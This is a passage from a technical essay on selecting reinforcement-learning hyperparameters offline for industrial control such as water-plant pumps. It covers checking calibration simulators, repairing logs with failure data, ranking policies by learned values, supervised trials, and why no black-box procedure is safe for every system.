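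One reason is that much of the error may not affect the choice between candidates. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) splits prediction error into a part shared by all candidate actions and a part from mispredicting how the outcome responds to the action. Over ten rounds of training on the PushT task, the shared part fell by 88% but the response part fell by only 22%. On the Cube task, they fell by 32% and 1%. The model's ranking of candidates improved more slowly than its total error suggested. These figures come from one training run per task, but they fit the condition for a reversal, in which any error common to both settings cancels out.

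A more basic limitation for a plant engineer is that the average covers only actions in the log. If no row shows the pump on fast with a nearly full tank, the model can be completely wrong about that action without raising its measured error. A high one-step error is a good reason to reject a model, but a low one doesn't show that the model is accurate in the gaps found in the audit.

### Which states the rollouts visit

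An engineer can check whether the model spends about the right amount of time in each kind of state, rather than whether it is in the right state at step 300. Coblin scaled every Acrobot reading to run from 0 to 1, divided the range into 20 bins and counted how often the rollouts fell into each. A model that lags a few steps behind the real pendulum still produces nearly the same counts.

These histograms immediately showed that the static model was flawed. They also showed flaws in the network trained on 50-step episodes, which had done slightly better on prediction error. In another comparison, nearest-neighbour rollouts became unstable when the model used one neighbour instead of three. Both kinds of network did well when their logs had good coverage, which surprised Coblin, who had expected their errors to accumulate.

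The experiment shows that histograms can reveal an unrealistic simulator that prediction error misses. Coblin did not use the network trained on short episodes to choose hyperparameters, so the experiment does not show that this simulator would have misranked the settings.

The check is also harder to apply to a plant. Coblin could run the same fixed policies in the model and in the real Acrobot task. An engineer who has only a log must run the old controller in the model, or an imitation of it if the controller was a person, and compare the results with a held-out part of the log. Running a new agent in the model would not help, because a new agent is supposed to visit states different from those in the log.

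Histograms of single readings can also miss bad combinations. A model might get the distributions of tank level and pump speed right separately, but run the pump on fast mostly when the tank is full. A table of level against pump speed, like the one in the audit, would catch this. But no table would catch a failure, such as an overflow, that is missing from both the log and the model, because the two would match.

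### Moves that the real system cannot make

Engineers usually know some rules that the plant cannot break. In the earlier pump example, a loose threshold let the model lower the tank level from 95% to 89% in one minute. If demand can never lower the level by more than two percentage points a minute, a simple program can flag that step. A check of individual states would miss it because both levels are ordinary.

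Coblin counted such violations in a square world of four rooms, 11 units on each side, where an agent must reach a goal. The agent can move at most one unit in each direction per step and loses a point for every step until it arrives. Each log had 19,000 transitions from a random policy and 1,000 from a near-optimal one. The agent was trained with soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that adds a bonus to the reward for varied actions. The *entropy temperature* sets the size of that bonus, so a higher value means more exploration. Coblin tried seven values from 0.05 to 0.95, with 30,000 learning steps per run.

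The neural network rarely made large jumps, but it often moved the agent into walls. The nearest-neighbour models could not do that because they return only logged states, but they made many moves longer than the real world allows. Using the Laplacian distance made these long moves more common but reduced the number of moves through walls.

In the real task, the best temperature was 0.35 or 0.5. The neural network's sensitivity curve closely followed the real one. Both nearest-neighbour models ranked 0.2 among the best temperatures, so an engineer using them might have chosen an agent that explores too little. Coblin suggests that the oversized jumps made the goal easier to reach, which would reduce the need to explore.

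That explanation is a hypothesis, and the result comes from one task and one hyperparameter. The result may also depend on the version of the nearest-neighbour model. Actions in this task are continuous, so the model has to search for similar states and actions together, and Coblin gave the two equal weight without knowing whether that was right. In Acrobot, which has only three actions, the nearest-neighbour models ranked learning rates well.

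Even so, the result suggests that a simple count of violations is unreliable. An engineer who rejected any model that produced impossible states would have discarded the network and kept the models that ranked worse. It is more useful to check whether a violation helps some settings more than others. For example, a shortcut to the goal helps agents that seldom explore, and a nearly full tank that empties itself helps agents that control the pump poorly.

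### Comparing sensitivity curves

On Acrobot, Coblin tested seven learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.1. In the real task, the three from 0.000001 to 0.0001 performed about equally well and better than the rest. With all four kinds of model, the selected learning rate was one of these three, and the order of the other four was roughly correct.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. A learning rate picked at random would have been in the good group three times out of seven. Performance also tends to vary with learning rate in a similar way on many tasks, because an agent with a tiny learning rate barely learns in 20,000 steps and an agent with a huge one becomes unstable. A model can reproduce that pattern without getting much else right. The entropy temperature was a harder test because its best value depends on what the agent finds when it explores.

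Part of this check doesn't require the real system. If the model's curve is nearly flat, either the hyperparameter hardly matters or the model scores bad values too highly. The second is a serious possibility when the log contains mostly successes. *GroundedDream* (2026) ran several versions of a robot policy, saved at different points in training, in learned models and in a conventional simulator. Two of the learned models overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions, which made the differences between versions look smaller than they were. The Cartpole models built from skilled controllers' logs had the same fault to a greater degree.

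With some real results, an engineer could correct the scores as well as check them. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) ranks fixed policies in a learned model and then corrects their scores with held-out real outcomes. For Data2Online, getting real outcomes would require letting agents learn on the plant with several of the candidate settings, which the engineer built the simulator to avoid.

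### Several models from one log

If a choice depends on a few unusual rows, models built from different parts of the log (a *bootstrapped ensemble*) should disagree about it. Coblin divides the log into consecutive blocks and leaves out a different one for each model, whereas a standard bootstrap draws rows at random with replacement. Leaving out blocks makes more sense with readings every second, because the rows on either side of a randomly dropped row would be nearly identical to it.

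Coblin combines the models' rankings by taking each setting's worst rank. Suppose there are three models and three settings, A, B and C. Two models rank A first, B second and C third, and the other model swaps A and B. The worst rank is then 2 for both A and B, and 3 for C. This rules out C but leaves A and B tied, even though two of the three models rank A above B. Averaging the ranks would break the tie, with 1.33 for A and 1.67 for B.

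Coblin describes the worst rank as a lower bound on a setting's performance. It is a cautious summary of the models' opinions, but it can give too much influence to the least informed model. Suppose all the storms in a log fall in one of five blocks, and only a careful setting copes with them. The careful setting learns slowly, so it comes last in the model without storms:

| Setting | Rank in the four models with storms | Rank in the model without | Worst rank |
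|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Moderate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reckless | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The rule ranks the moderate setting first and the careful and reckless settings equally. The engineer would learn more by finding out why one model's results differ from those of the other four.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because the models share most of their data. With five blocks, each model is trained on four, and any two models share three of those. If each model instead leaves out a random tenth of the rows, as Wang and colleagues suggested, any two share about 90% of their data. Models built this way will often agree simply because they are nearly identical.

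The five models also share every gap in the log. If they use the same distance measure and a loose threshold, all five will repeat the earlier mistake of predicting that fast pumping lowers a nearly full tank. All five may then rank the reckless setting first, so its worst rank across the five models will be 1. The spread between the models measures only how much the answer depends on which part of the log they saw, not the effect of what the log never recorded. Adding a different kind of model, such as a neural network, to the nearest-neighbour ones varies the guesses about missing rows, but no data supports any of them.

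### Starting at the danger limit

None of these checks is aimed at the fault that did most harm in Cartpole. An engineer can look for it by putting the model in a dangerous state, applying an action that should cause a failure and seeing what happens. For the pump, suppose that fast pumping raises the level by about two points a minute. The test might go like this:

1. Start the model with the tank at 95% and hold the pump on fast for ten minutes. The tank should overflow in about three.
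2. Start it in the same state with the pump off. The tank should not overflow.
3. Repeat both a hundred times, from several states near the limit. Record the overflows, the total reward and how often the model falls back on its default return.
4. Do the same for every other kind of failure, such as a tank running dry.

Nobody has to flood a real tank for this. The operators, the pump's specifications or a simple calculation can supply the expected result.

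If the tank never overflows in step 1, the model cannot be trusted to separate careful settings from reckless ones. A nearest-neighbour model built from a log without overflows is certain to have this problem unless it ends the episode with a default return. If it does, the engineer should check that the default is a penalty, not a bonus as in the earlier example.

Step 2 matters because a model may predict failure for everything. *World Models Dream of Success* reports this kind of comparison for robot simulators, using action sequences that succeeded or failed when the team executed them. On one group of tasks, a simulator distinguished successful sequences from failing ones no better than chance. It predicted success for only 2.5% of the failing sequences, but that was because it predicted failure for nearly every sequence, including 99.4% of the successful ones.

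A related test suggests that learned simulators often get these limits wrong. *WorldFailBench* used 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a small change, such as turning an object, sharply reduced a robot policy's success rate in a conventional simulator. It then ran the same policies on both scenes of each pair in seven learned models. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%), the learned model understated the drop. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced the success rate from 100% to zero in the conventional simulator, but four of the learned models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Chance is unlikely to explain these errors, because repeating the runs in the conventional simulator reproduced the direction of the effect in at least 95% of pairs for every kind of scene change.

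However, a log of successes does not determine the test's result, as the realistic failures in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* showed. An engineer therefore has to run the test.

Wang and colleagues did not report such a test for Cartpole, but they could have used the earlier example of pushing the cart left while the pole leans right. The models built from the expert's logs would probably have predicted that the pole would stay up.

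Passing the test shows that a failure can happen in the model, but not that failures happen often enough to rank the settings correctly. The test also covers only the dangers that somebody thought to include.

### The water-plant study

Coblin and colleagues studied 480 sensors on a small pilot plant at Drayton Valley that received the same incoming water as the full-size plant. They removed sensors with constant or persistently missing readings and added inputs for the plant's mode of operation, which left 142 inputs. Their main dataset covered one week and had about 350,000 transitions, though a full week at one reading a second would have given about 605,000.

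The agent predicted a return with one sensor's readings in place of rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, readings from the next couple of minutes have the most weight. The team made separate predictions for membrane pressure, water temperature and cloudiness. The hyperparameter was the learning rate, and the score was the prediction error, so lower was better.

The agent only made predictions, which could not affect the plant's readings. Coblin and colleagues could therefore draw the true sensitivity curves by replaying later readings in their original order. They call this the "Online" setting, although no agent was connected to the plant.

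The two neural networks collapsed early in the 30,000-step rollouts, which covered a little over eight hours of plant time. They lasted longest when predicting pressure, where the thesis reports that both settled towards a constant value after about 500 steps. Both had produced good rollouts in Acrobot. The plant has far more inputs, more noise and conditions that change over time, and Coblin leaves open which of these caused the collapse.

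Realistic rollouts did not reliably indicate a good ranking. Coblin had expected the Laplacian model, whose rollouts were the most realistic for all three sensors, to rank learning rates better than the Euclidean one. The thesis also reports that the GRU (the network with a memory) roughly matched the true curve for pressure, even though its simulated pressure hardly changed. The later paper, however, describes both networks' curves as poor. If the GRU's curve was right, the likely reason is that very small and very large learning rates do badly on almost any signal, which also made the Acrobot test easy.

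The true curves also had wide flat regions. For temperature, four learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01 performed about equally well. The Euclidean model reproduced this, but the Laplacian model made 0.001 look worse than the others and 0.01 look better. For pressure, three learning rates were practically tied on the replayed data, but the worst-rank method ranked them without showing that the differences were negligible.

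The rollouts were difficult to judge because two pressure curves can have the same shape but be a few minutes apart. The team therefore used *dynamic time warping*, which stretches and compresses the time axis to line up two sequences before measuring the distance between them. Three candidate Laplacian representations had similar scores on the usual validation measure, but their pressure rollouts differed greatly in quality, with warped distances from real data of 0.023, 0.043 and 0.080. The team chose the final representation partly by this distance, using pressure alone, which may be one reason its pressure rollouts look so good.

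The same measure produced the mixed results for the year-long model. The team used 30 starting points from each of three later periods. Under the most common alignment rule, the year's data reduced the average distance for temperature from 910 to 782 but increased it for cloudiness from 155 to 195 and for pressure from 414 to 483. For pressure, one of the four alignment rules slightly favoured the longer dataset. By eye, the year-long model showed a wider range of behaviour, but an engineer needs the right behaviour for the coming month, and a model of the whole year has no obvious way to select it.

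The deployment experiment described earlier gave the agent and the calibration model separate halves of a year's data. In a less successful version, which appears only in Coblin's thesis, both used the full year. Whatever the deployment period, the calibration model then ranked a learning rate of 0.000001 best, a rate so low that the agent hardly learns at all. The agent had already learned from the data that the model was reproducing, so it gained little from further learning. Anyone who includes starting weights among the hyperparameters should therefore learn the weights and the calibration model from separate parts of the log.

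In these deployment tests, the team scored each run on its final quarter so that early errors would not dominate. That is reasonable for a forecaster, but scoring a controller this way would leave out the early errors that $\text{Perf}$ is meant to count.

The study also avoided the main difficulty in choosing settings for a controller, because its agent took no actions. It tested every learning rate on the same stream of simulated readings, so any error in that stream affected all the candidates. When an agent controls the pumps, different settings lead it into different states. One setting may keep the agent in states where the log has thousands of rows, while another may have it spend its first day in states where the log has none. The simulator's errors can then differ enough between settings to reverse their ranking.

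The team tested only changes caused by the seasons, the condition of the equipment and the water itself, all under the existing controls. The results therefore give no evidence about how well a calibration model would rank agents whose actions put the plant in states its log doesn't cover.

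## Repairing the data or choosing by other means

An engineer whose simulated tank never overflows can add the missing data to the log and rebuild the calibration model, or choose hyperparameters without a simulator. Repairing the data usually suits an agent that will keep learning, because nearly all methods that don't use a simulator rank fixed policies.

### Adding the missing failures

Old incident records are the easiest place to look, but a model can use them only if they include sensor readings. A shift-book entry about the tank overflowing contains no state, action or next state. If the control system saved its readings from the half hour before the overflow, the engineer gains about 30 usable rows.

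Those rows are a biased sample because nobody reports a tank that almost overflowed. Suppose that running the pump fast with the tank above 90% causes an overflow only one time in five, because demand usually lowers the level in time. A model that has only the incident rows for this action will predict an overflow every time. The error is on the safe side, but it makes the action look five times as dangerous as it is and favours settings that hardly explore. The engineer can correct for this by finding near misses in the archived readings and adding them too.

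Adding incident clips to the log can also skew the start states, because the search loop draws them from the log. If the engineer adds 20 clips to the 50 runs of the pump log as though they were ordinary runs, 29% of the start states will be moments shortly before an accident. The engineer should therefore use the clips for transitions but not for start states.

Where no records exist, the operators can run short tests near the limits. They might set the pump to fast for three minutes at levels of 60%, 75% and 85%, with someone at the switch, and repeat this at different times of day. None of these tests produces an overflow, but they measure how quickly the level rises, and a physical rule can supply the rest. If $L_t$ is the level in percent, $V$ the tank's volume, $q(A_t)$ the inflow for the chosen pump setting and $D_t$ the demand, then

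$$L_{t+1} = L_t + 100\,\frac{q(A_t) - D_t}{V}$$

The tank holds 100 cubic metres, the fast pump delivers 4 cubic metres a minute and demand is 2, so the level rises two percentage points a minute. From 95%, it is above 100% after three minutes. The program then applies the overflow penalty and ends the episode.

The formula has to replace the nearest-neighbour model's predicted level, which would otherwise never exceed 100%. The model can still supply the other readings, though it will sometimes pair a level of 97% with a pressure recorded when the level was 89%. Many dangers also have no formula this simple. A clogged membrane, for instance, depends on months of history.

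Adding failed attempts to the training data may not be enough to repair a simulator. In the *World Models Dream of Success* experiments, a third of the failing actions still looked successful after the simulators had trained on failed attempts. The experiments measured how often failures looked like successes, so this result doesn't show that the repaired simulators would rank hyperparameters better.

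### Filling in actions that nobody took

Sometimes the log lacks an action. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem on a bus route in Chengdu. More passengers are waiting when a late bus arrives, so it falls further behind while the bus after it catches up. Operators can restore the spacing by holding a bus at a stop for a short time, but the GPS records included no held buses.

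The team treated slow journeys as if they were holds. A bus that takes 20 seconds longer than usual to reach the next stop arrives about when it would have arrived after a 20-second hold and an ordinary journey. For a stretch of road with mean travel time $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a journey of length $y$ receives the artificial holding time

$$h = \frac{W}{\eta\,\sigma}\max(0,\; y - \mathbb{E}[Y])$$

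up to a maximum of $W$, where $\eta$ is a tuning constant. If $W$ is 60 seconds, $\sigma$ is 30 and $\eta$ is 2, the fraction equals 1 and the hold equals the delay. Fast journeys count as no hold, since a bus cannot wait for a negative time.

Shen and colleagues proved a bound on how far these artificial transitions can differ from those of real holds. The bound grows with $\sigma$, so more variable traffic supplies a wider range of actions but less faithful transitions. It also assumes that travel times on a given stretch are independent and come from one distribution, which a traffic jam would violate.

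They tested the method in a simulator fitted to the route, which has 43 stops. A policy trained on 50 morning peaks without any holding needed about 25% less holding time than a standard spacing rule for the same regularity. A policy trained on 50 peaks controlled by that rule did worse than the rule itself. They suggest that the rule produced a narrower range of states and actions than the random delays did. The experiment concerned learning a fixed policy, but it is another case in which a sensible controller produced less useful data.

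The pump log contains a similar substitute. If fast pumping adds 2 cubic metres a minute more than slow pumping, a minute of slow pumping when demand drops by 2 cubic metres shows how fast pumping would have changed the level. It doesn't show the effect on energy use or pipe pressure, which the engineer would have to work out separately.

### Adding success and mixing controllers

If the log shows constant trouble, the engineer needs to add examples of good operation instead. The engineer can ask the best operators to run the plant for a few weeks, or recover records from a period when it ran well. This is usually safer than collecting failures, since the plant is supposed to run well anyway. The new runs should be long enough to show slow drifts.

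When the data lacks both failures and successes, a mixture of controllers can supply them. Coblin built the four-room gridworld logs this way, with 95% of the transitions from a random policy and 5% from a near-optimal one. The random transitions include varied actions across the rooms, while the near-optimal ones add direct routes to the goal.

Mixing logs would also, in principle, address both gaps in the Cartpole data. Combining half of a near-optimal log with half of a random one would give 10,000 transitions, including long stretches of balancing. At least 20 failures would come from the near-optimal controller, mostly at the ends of the track, and at least 200 from the random controller, mostly falling poles. Wang and colleagues took each Cartpole log from a single controller, so the benefit of mixing them is still a guess. The gridworld result is a reason for caution, because the nearest-neighbour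 models ranked exploration settings imperfectly even with a mixed log.

The right proportions depend on the model. A nearest-neighbour model uses only the closest rows, so a few hundred good examples can determine its predictions in states where they are the only data. A neural network that minimises average error over the log gives those rows only 5% of the weight, unless the engineer samples them more often.

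No plant will accept 95% random actions. In a safer design, operators control the pump except for 5% of the time that the tank is between 20% and 80% full, when a program picks the setting at random. If the tank is in that range for 8,000 of 10,000 minutes, the log will include 400 minutes of random actions, or about 133 for each setting. Blocks of five or ten minutes would be more informative than isolated minutes, because a new agent may repeat a bad action several times before it learns to stop. This design still collects no random actions in the dangerous region, so the tests and the physical rule are needed there.

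Logs from different periods may also come from different machinery. If the plant replaced its pump last year, "fast" may mean 3 cubic metres a minute in the old rows and 4 in the new ones. A nearest-neighbour model would then switch between the two pumps at random. The engineer can convert the pump settings to flow rates before combining the logs, or leave the old rows out.

### Starting from a copy of the old controller

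Another approach is to change the agent so that it needs less from the log. Wang and colleagues proposed, but did not test, starting the agent with a policy copied from the logged behaviour. The usual way to make the copy is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy $\pi$ to give the logged actions high probability:

$$\max_\pi \sum_t \log \pi(A_t \mid S_t)$$

The search loop can give every candidate the same copied policy as its starting weights and compare step sizes and exploration temperatures from there.

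The audit of the pump log shows why this narrows the coverage needed. When the tank is above 90% full, an untrained agent picks "fast" about a third of the time, and the log has no example of that. A good copy picks "off" about 97% of the time and "fast" almost never. At least at first, the agent therefore visits states and takes actions that the model has some data on.

In Cartpole, a copy of the skilled controller would seldom drop the pole. Most of its failures would occur at the ends of the track, like those in the controller's log. Copying would also remove much of the near-random stage in which settings differ most, so a good or bad ranking of them would make less difference.

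The protection fades as the agent learns. Exploration moves the agent away from the old behaviour, and the copied policy has no estimates of future reward, so poor early estimates can quickly make it worse. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) found in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained on a log and then improved online sometimes stalled or got worse after initial progress.

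Copying the behaviour in the data can still be a strong baseline. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) compared ten offline algorithms on nine datasets. Three of the algorithms train a policy using a learned simulator, and none of the three beat behaviour cloning on the datasets that did not involve walking or running robots. The comparison concerned fixed policies, but it suggests that an engineer should not expect a policy learned in a calibration model to be a better starting point than one copied from the data.

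### Ranking policies by their learned values

If the simulator still fails its checks, the engineer can train one policy offline for each setting and use the log to choose among the trained policies. The chosen policy can run the plant unchanged or serve as the starting policy for a learner. However, the ranking is not direct evidence of which policy will improve fastest or which settings the learner should then use.

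A common score is the return that a policy expects from typical start states. *Fitted Q evaluation* estimates it by holding the policy $\pi$ fixed and repeatedly adjusting an action-value function $Q$ so that, on the logged transitions,

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

The score is the average of $Q$ over the log's start states, with actions chosen by $\pi$. Computing it requires no simulated episodes, but the method assumes that $Q$ is accurate for the actions $\pi$ prefers, including any missing from the log.

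Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) ran the first large test of this approach in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 256 policies for each of ten simulated tasks and ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its true value. The policies came from three algorithms: behaviour cloning, CRR (which imitates the logged actions but favours those with high estimated value) and D4PG (which maximises estimated value).

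The value estimates that the algorithms produced during training were too high on every task. On the humanoid tasks, they sometimes ranked a D4PG policy first when it was the worst. Re-estimating the values with fitted Q evaluation reduced the overestimation considerably. The rank correlation with true performance was then above 0.9 on most tasks for the two algorithms that stay close to the logged data, but it remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks.

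They did not study how these results depend on the controller that generated the log, the same issue that caused problems with the Cartpole simulators. They also left open how to choose the hyperparameters of fitted Q evaluation itself. Wang and colleagues later wrote that value-based selection had a mixed record.

Shen and colleagues used a simpler version for their buses, ranking policies by the average value estimate at the end of training. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.67 with simulated performance, and the scores separated a cluster of useless policies from a cluster of good ones. The best policy overall kept the standard deviation of the gaps between buses to 96 seconds, with an average hold of 28 seconds. Among the five top-ranked policies, one achieved 98 seconds with the same average hold, while the others ranged from 111 to 125 seconds. The team suggests running the top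 few on the real system on different days and keeping the best.

Unlike Paine and colleagues, Shen and colleagues got estimates that were too low. They attribute this to the uncontrolled log, which mostly covered poor service. So the direction of the error seems to depend on the data-collection policy here too, although the two studies also used different algorithms and tasks.

### Splitting a small log more than once

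An engineer normally trains on one part of the log and evaluates on the rest, but with a small log the result can depend on how the runs are split. In the pump log, the tank ran dry in four of the 50 runs. A random split into two halves puts all four in the same half about 11% of the time, leaving either the training half or the evaluation half without any.

Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022), recommend repeating the split. For each of $K$ random splits, their method trains one policy per candidate setting on one half of the log and estimates each policy's value on the other half. It then averages the $K$ estimates for each setting and uses the setting with the highest average to train a final policy on the whole log.

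On some tasks, a single split of the data provably has a substantial chance of choosing badly, while the average over more and more splits eventually finds the best setting. The proof uses a log of random behaviour in which good runs are rare. It does not cover logs where the value estimates are badly wrong.

In the experiments, five random splits did at least as well as five-fold cross-validation, which divides the log into five parts and evaluates on each in turn:

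| Task | Five-fold cross-validation | Two random splits | Five random splits | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment, 200 patients | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
| Sepsis treatment with hidden information, 1,000 patients | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
| Robot transport, 200 demonstrations | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot), medium-quality log | 1,304.53 | 1,296.87 | 1,304.54 | 1,392.93 |

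The figures are true returns in simulation, and higher is better. Nie and colleagues explain that five-fold cross-validation leaves too few patients in each evaluation set. They compared up to 540 candidates on the sepsis task with hidden information, where the advantage over a single split shrank as the log grew to 5,000 patients.

This method comes closer to choosing hyperparameters than ranking finished policies does, because it scores each setting by the policies it produces from several training sets. But it scores settings for learning from a log, and a step size that works well for 250,000 updates on fixed data may be a poor choice for an agent learning from its own mistakes at the plant. Repeated splits also cannot reveal an overflow that occurs in none of the 50 runs.

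### Tournaments between value estimates

Fitted Q evaluation can give different answers with different network sizes or step sizes, so the engineer has to decide which answer to believe. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) presents a method that takes one fixed policy and several estimates $Q_1, \dots, Q_K$ of its action values, and selects one of the estimates. It does not select a policy or a learner.

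The obvious test is to compute how far each estimate is from the logged reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

$$\delta_i = Q_i(S,A) - R - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q_i(S',a')\right]$$

and to pick the one with the smallest average $\delta_i^2$. When outcomes are partly random, however, even the correct estimate has a positive average $\delta_i^2$, and a wrong estimate that hardly varies between states can score better.

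The tournament uses a different property of the correct estimate. Its $\delta$ averages zero in every state, so it also averages zero after multiplication by any function of the state and action. The method multiplies each $\delta_i$ by the difference $h_{ij} = Q_i - Q_j$ from every rival. If rival $j$ happens to be correct, $h_{ij}$ is exactly the error in estimate $i$, and the product exposes it. The score of $i$ against $j$ is

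$$\left|\overline{h_{ij}\,\delta_i}\right| - \tfrac14\left|\overline{h_{ij}\,(h_{ij} - \gamma h'_{ij})}\right|$$

where a bar means an average over held-out rows and $h'_{ij}$ is the expected difference at the next state under the policy. The subtracted term keeps a very bad rival from making a good estimate look poor. The winner is the estimate whose highest score against any rival is lowest.

The guarantee for this version requires a condition that can fail when the policy behaves differently from the log. The condition holds if $\gamma^2 C < 1$, where $C$ is the largest ratio between how often a state-action pair occurs one step later under the policy and how often it occurs in the log. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ would have to be below about 1.02, so the policy would have to behave almost exactly like the old controller. van der Laan and colleagues call this requirement stronger than necessary.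 Their weighted version avoids the condition but has to estimate density ratios.

On 60 Hopper test cases, the estimates selected by the tournament missed the policy's true value by an average of 1.78 points, compared with 6.75 for picking the smallest average $\delta_i^2$. On 60 cases with poor coverage, the average errors were 5.26 and 12.02. The tournament reduced the error in both groups, but its error was about three times as large when coverage was poor.

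On a harder benchmark of 220 cases, the average error was about 60% of the range of the policies' true values. Errors that large could easily reverse a ranking unless they were about the same for every policy. Paine and colleagues had left open how to tune fitted Q evaluation. An engineer can use a tournament to tune it, but would have to run one for every policy and then still compare the results.

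### Small trials on the real system

If the plant can tolerate a few supervised runs, the engineer can compare candidates directly on the plant. Jackson and colleagues argue that much published work in offline reinforcement learning depends on such trials without counting them. They distinguish four cases: deploying one policy with no trials, choosing among several before deployment, choosing among several after deployment, and deploying one policy that keeps learning.

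To measure what is lost by choosing a policy before deployment, they trained 20 policies for each algorithm and dataset and drew eight of them at random. A bandit algorithm similar to UCB1 then chose which of the eight to run in each trial. Each trial gave the return of one episode. After each trial, they recorded the true average return of the policy that looked best so far. They repeated the process 500 times, with a new random draw each time.

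More trials usually improved the choice, but on some datasets they first made it worse. *Distractor policies* caused this, because they had lower average returns than the best policies but occasionally scored higher. Suppose a steady policy scores 900 in every run, while each distractor scores 1,000 in 60% of runs and 400 in the rest, for an average of 760. After one run of each policy, a single distractor outscores the steady policy 60% of the time, and at least one of three distractors does so 94% of the time.

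Testing eight pump policies once each, at 200 minutes per run, would take about 27 hours. The example suggests that the engineer should plan several runs per policy and look at the worst results as well as the average.

These trials also rank fixed policies. Bozkurt and colleagues studied policies that keep learning, so their method is the closest of these alternatives to the engineer's original task. For each dataset, they trained 16 policies with four algorithms, two step sizes and two batch sizes (the number of logged transitions in each update). They then allowed a total of one million steps in the simulated task to improve and test the policies.

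The method works in rounds of 5,000 steps, with 4,000 for learning and 1,000 for testing. After each round, it fits a straight line to the candidate's recent scores and forecasts its performance a few rounds ahead, with a margin for uncertainty. It gives the next round to the candidate whose forecast needs the smallest multiple of its margin added to reach the best score so far. Promising candidates therefore get most of the budget, but uncertain ones can still be chosen.

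| Way of choosing | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best of the 16 policies, with no further learning | 28.6 |
| Continue training one policy picked at random | 64.3 |
| Divide the budget equally among all 16 | 63.1 |
| Active selection | 82.3 |

A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches the best policy that any candidate would have reached with the whole budget. On the double-pendulum task, the best starting policy scored under 1 before further learning, but active selection reached 100. Ranking the starting policies would have been nearly useless there, because almost all the differences that mattered arose during later learning.

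The method was weaker on two simulated locomotion tasks, averaging 65 on Swimmer and 54 on Ant. Candidates on these tasks can go a long time without improving, so the forecasts give little basis for choosing among them.

For a water plant, time is a bigger obstacle. At one decision a minute, one round takes three and a half days and a million steps take almost two years. The scores also measure only the final policy, so they leave out the damage done during learning, which $\text{Perf}$ includes. An engineer could reasonably use such trials to compare two or three settings that passed an earlier check, with operators ready to take over.

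### Choosing a remedy

The table assumes that the engineer has already audited the log and tested the simulator at the danger limits.

| Fault found | Remedy | Cost | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind of failure is missing | Add incident readings and near misses | Staff time to recover old data | How often the failure would occur under a new agent |
| No examples of a risky action | Run short tests near the limit and add a physical rule for failure | Supervision and some disruption | Dangers that have no simple formula |
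| An action is missing everywhere | Use natural disturbances that have the same effect | Analysis, and expert knowledge of the system | Side effects that the disturbance does not share |
| No long periods of success | Record competent control | Weeks of skilled operation | Problems slower than the new runs |
| Failures and success are both missing | Mix logs from different controllers, with limited random actions | Less efficient operation while logging | The right proportions, and whether the ranking improves |
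| A new agent would leave the log at once | Start from a copy of the old controller | The agent inherits the controller's habits | How soon learning takes it outside the log; nobody has tested this for choosing settings |
| The simulator is beyond repair, but a fixed policy will do | Rank policies by learned values, with repeated splits if the log is small and a tournament to choose each value estimate | Computing time | Errors for actions missing from the log |
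| The simulator is beyond repair, and the agent must keep learning | Compare a few settings in supervised trials | Days or weeks per setting, with some risk to the plant | Settings that start slowly and improve later |

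## Why no automatic procedure is safe for every system

After the Cartpole failure, Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues concluded that "there is no general black-box strategy for deployment". Such a strategy would take any log and any list of candidate settings and return a safe choice, without anyone having to understand the system. The Cartpole failure illustrates this claim but doesn't prove it, because it involved only one kind of simulator on one task, and a better simulator might lead to a good choice from the same logs. Ruling out every possible program requires a different argument, which depends only on what the log leaves out.

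### Two plants with the same log

Imagine two water plants whose operators never run the pump on fast when the tank is nearly full. In the first plant, doing so would be harmless, because a spare tank catches the excess, and it would let the agent store more water while electricity is cheap. In the second plant, it would flood the pump room. Setting A explores a lot and will soon try it. Setting B explores so little that it never does. Their scores after deployment are:

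| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| First plant | 100 | 60 |
| Second plant | 20 | 60 |

The plants differ only in what happens after an action the operators never take, so any log is equally likely to come from either. A program that uses only the log has to treat them alike. If it picks A, it loses 40 points in the second plant, and if it picks B, it loses 40 in the first.

Tossing a coin helps a little. Suppose the program picks A with probability $p$, which must be the same for both plants. Its expected selection regret is

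$$40(1-p) \text{ in the first plant}, \qquad 40p \text{ in the second}$$

These add up to 40, so at least one is 20 or more. With $p = ½$, both are exactly 20. These are averages over many tosses. But as Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues point out, an engineer usually has one dataset and one chance to deploy, and will lose either nothing or the full 40.

The argument does not depend on how the program works, so it applies to neural networks, ensembles of models and any search method. Another ten years of logs from the same operators would not help. Choosing a pessimistic default return amounts to assuming that the real plant is the second one, while choosing an optimistic default amounts to assuming that it is the first. Either assumption may be sensible, but justifying it requires information from outside the log.

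The argument shows that for any program there is some plant on which its expected loss is substantial, but not that bad choices are common. The nearest-neighbour model did well on Acrobot and Puddle World, and Paine and colleagues were optimistic about ranking offline policies once they had controlled the learning algorithm and the way of estimating values. But an engineer cannot tell from the log alone whether the plant is one of the easy cases.

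### What gets around the argument

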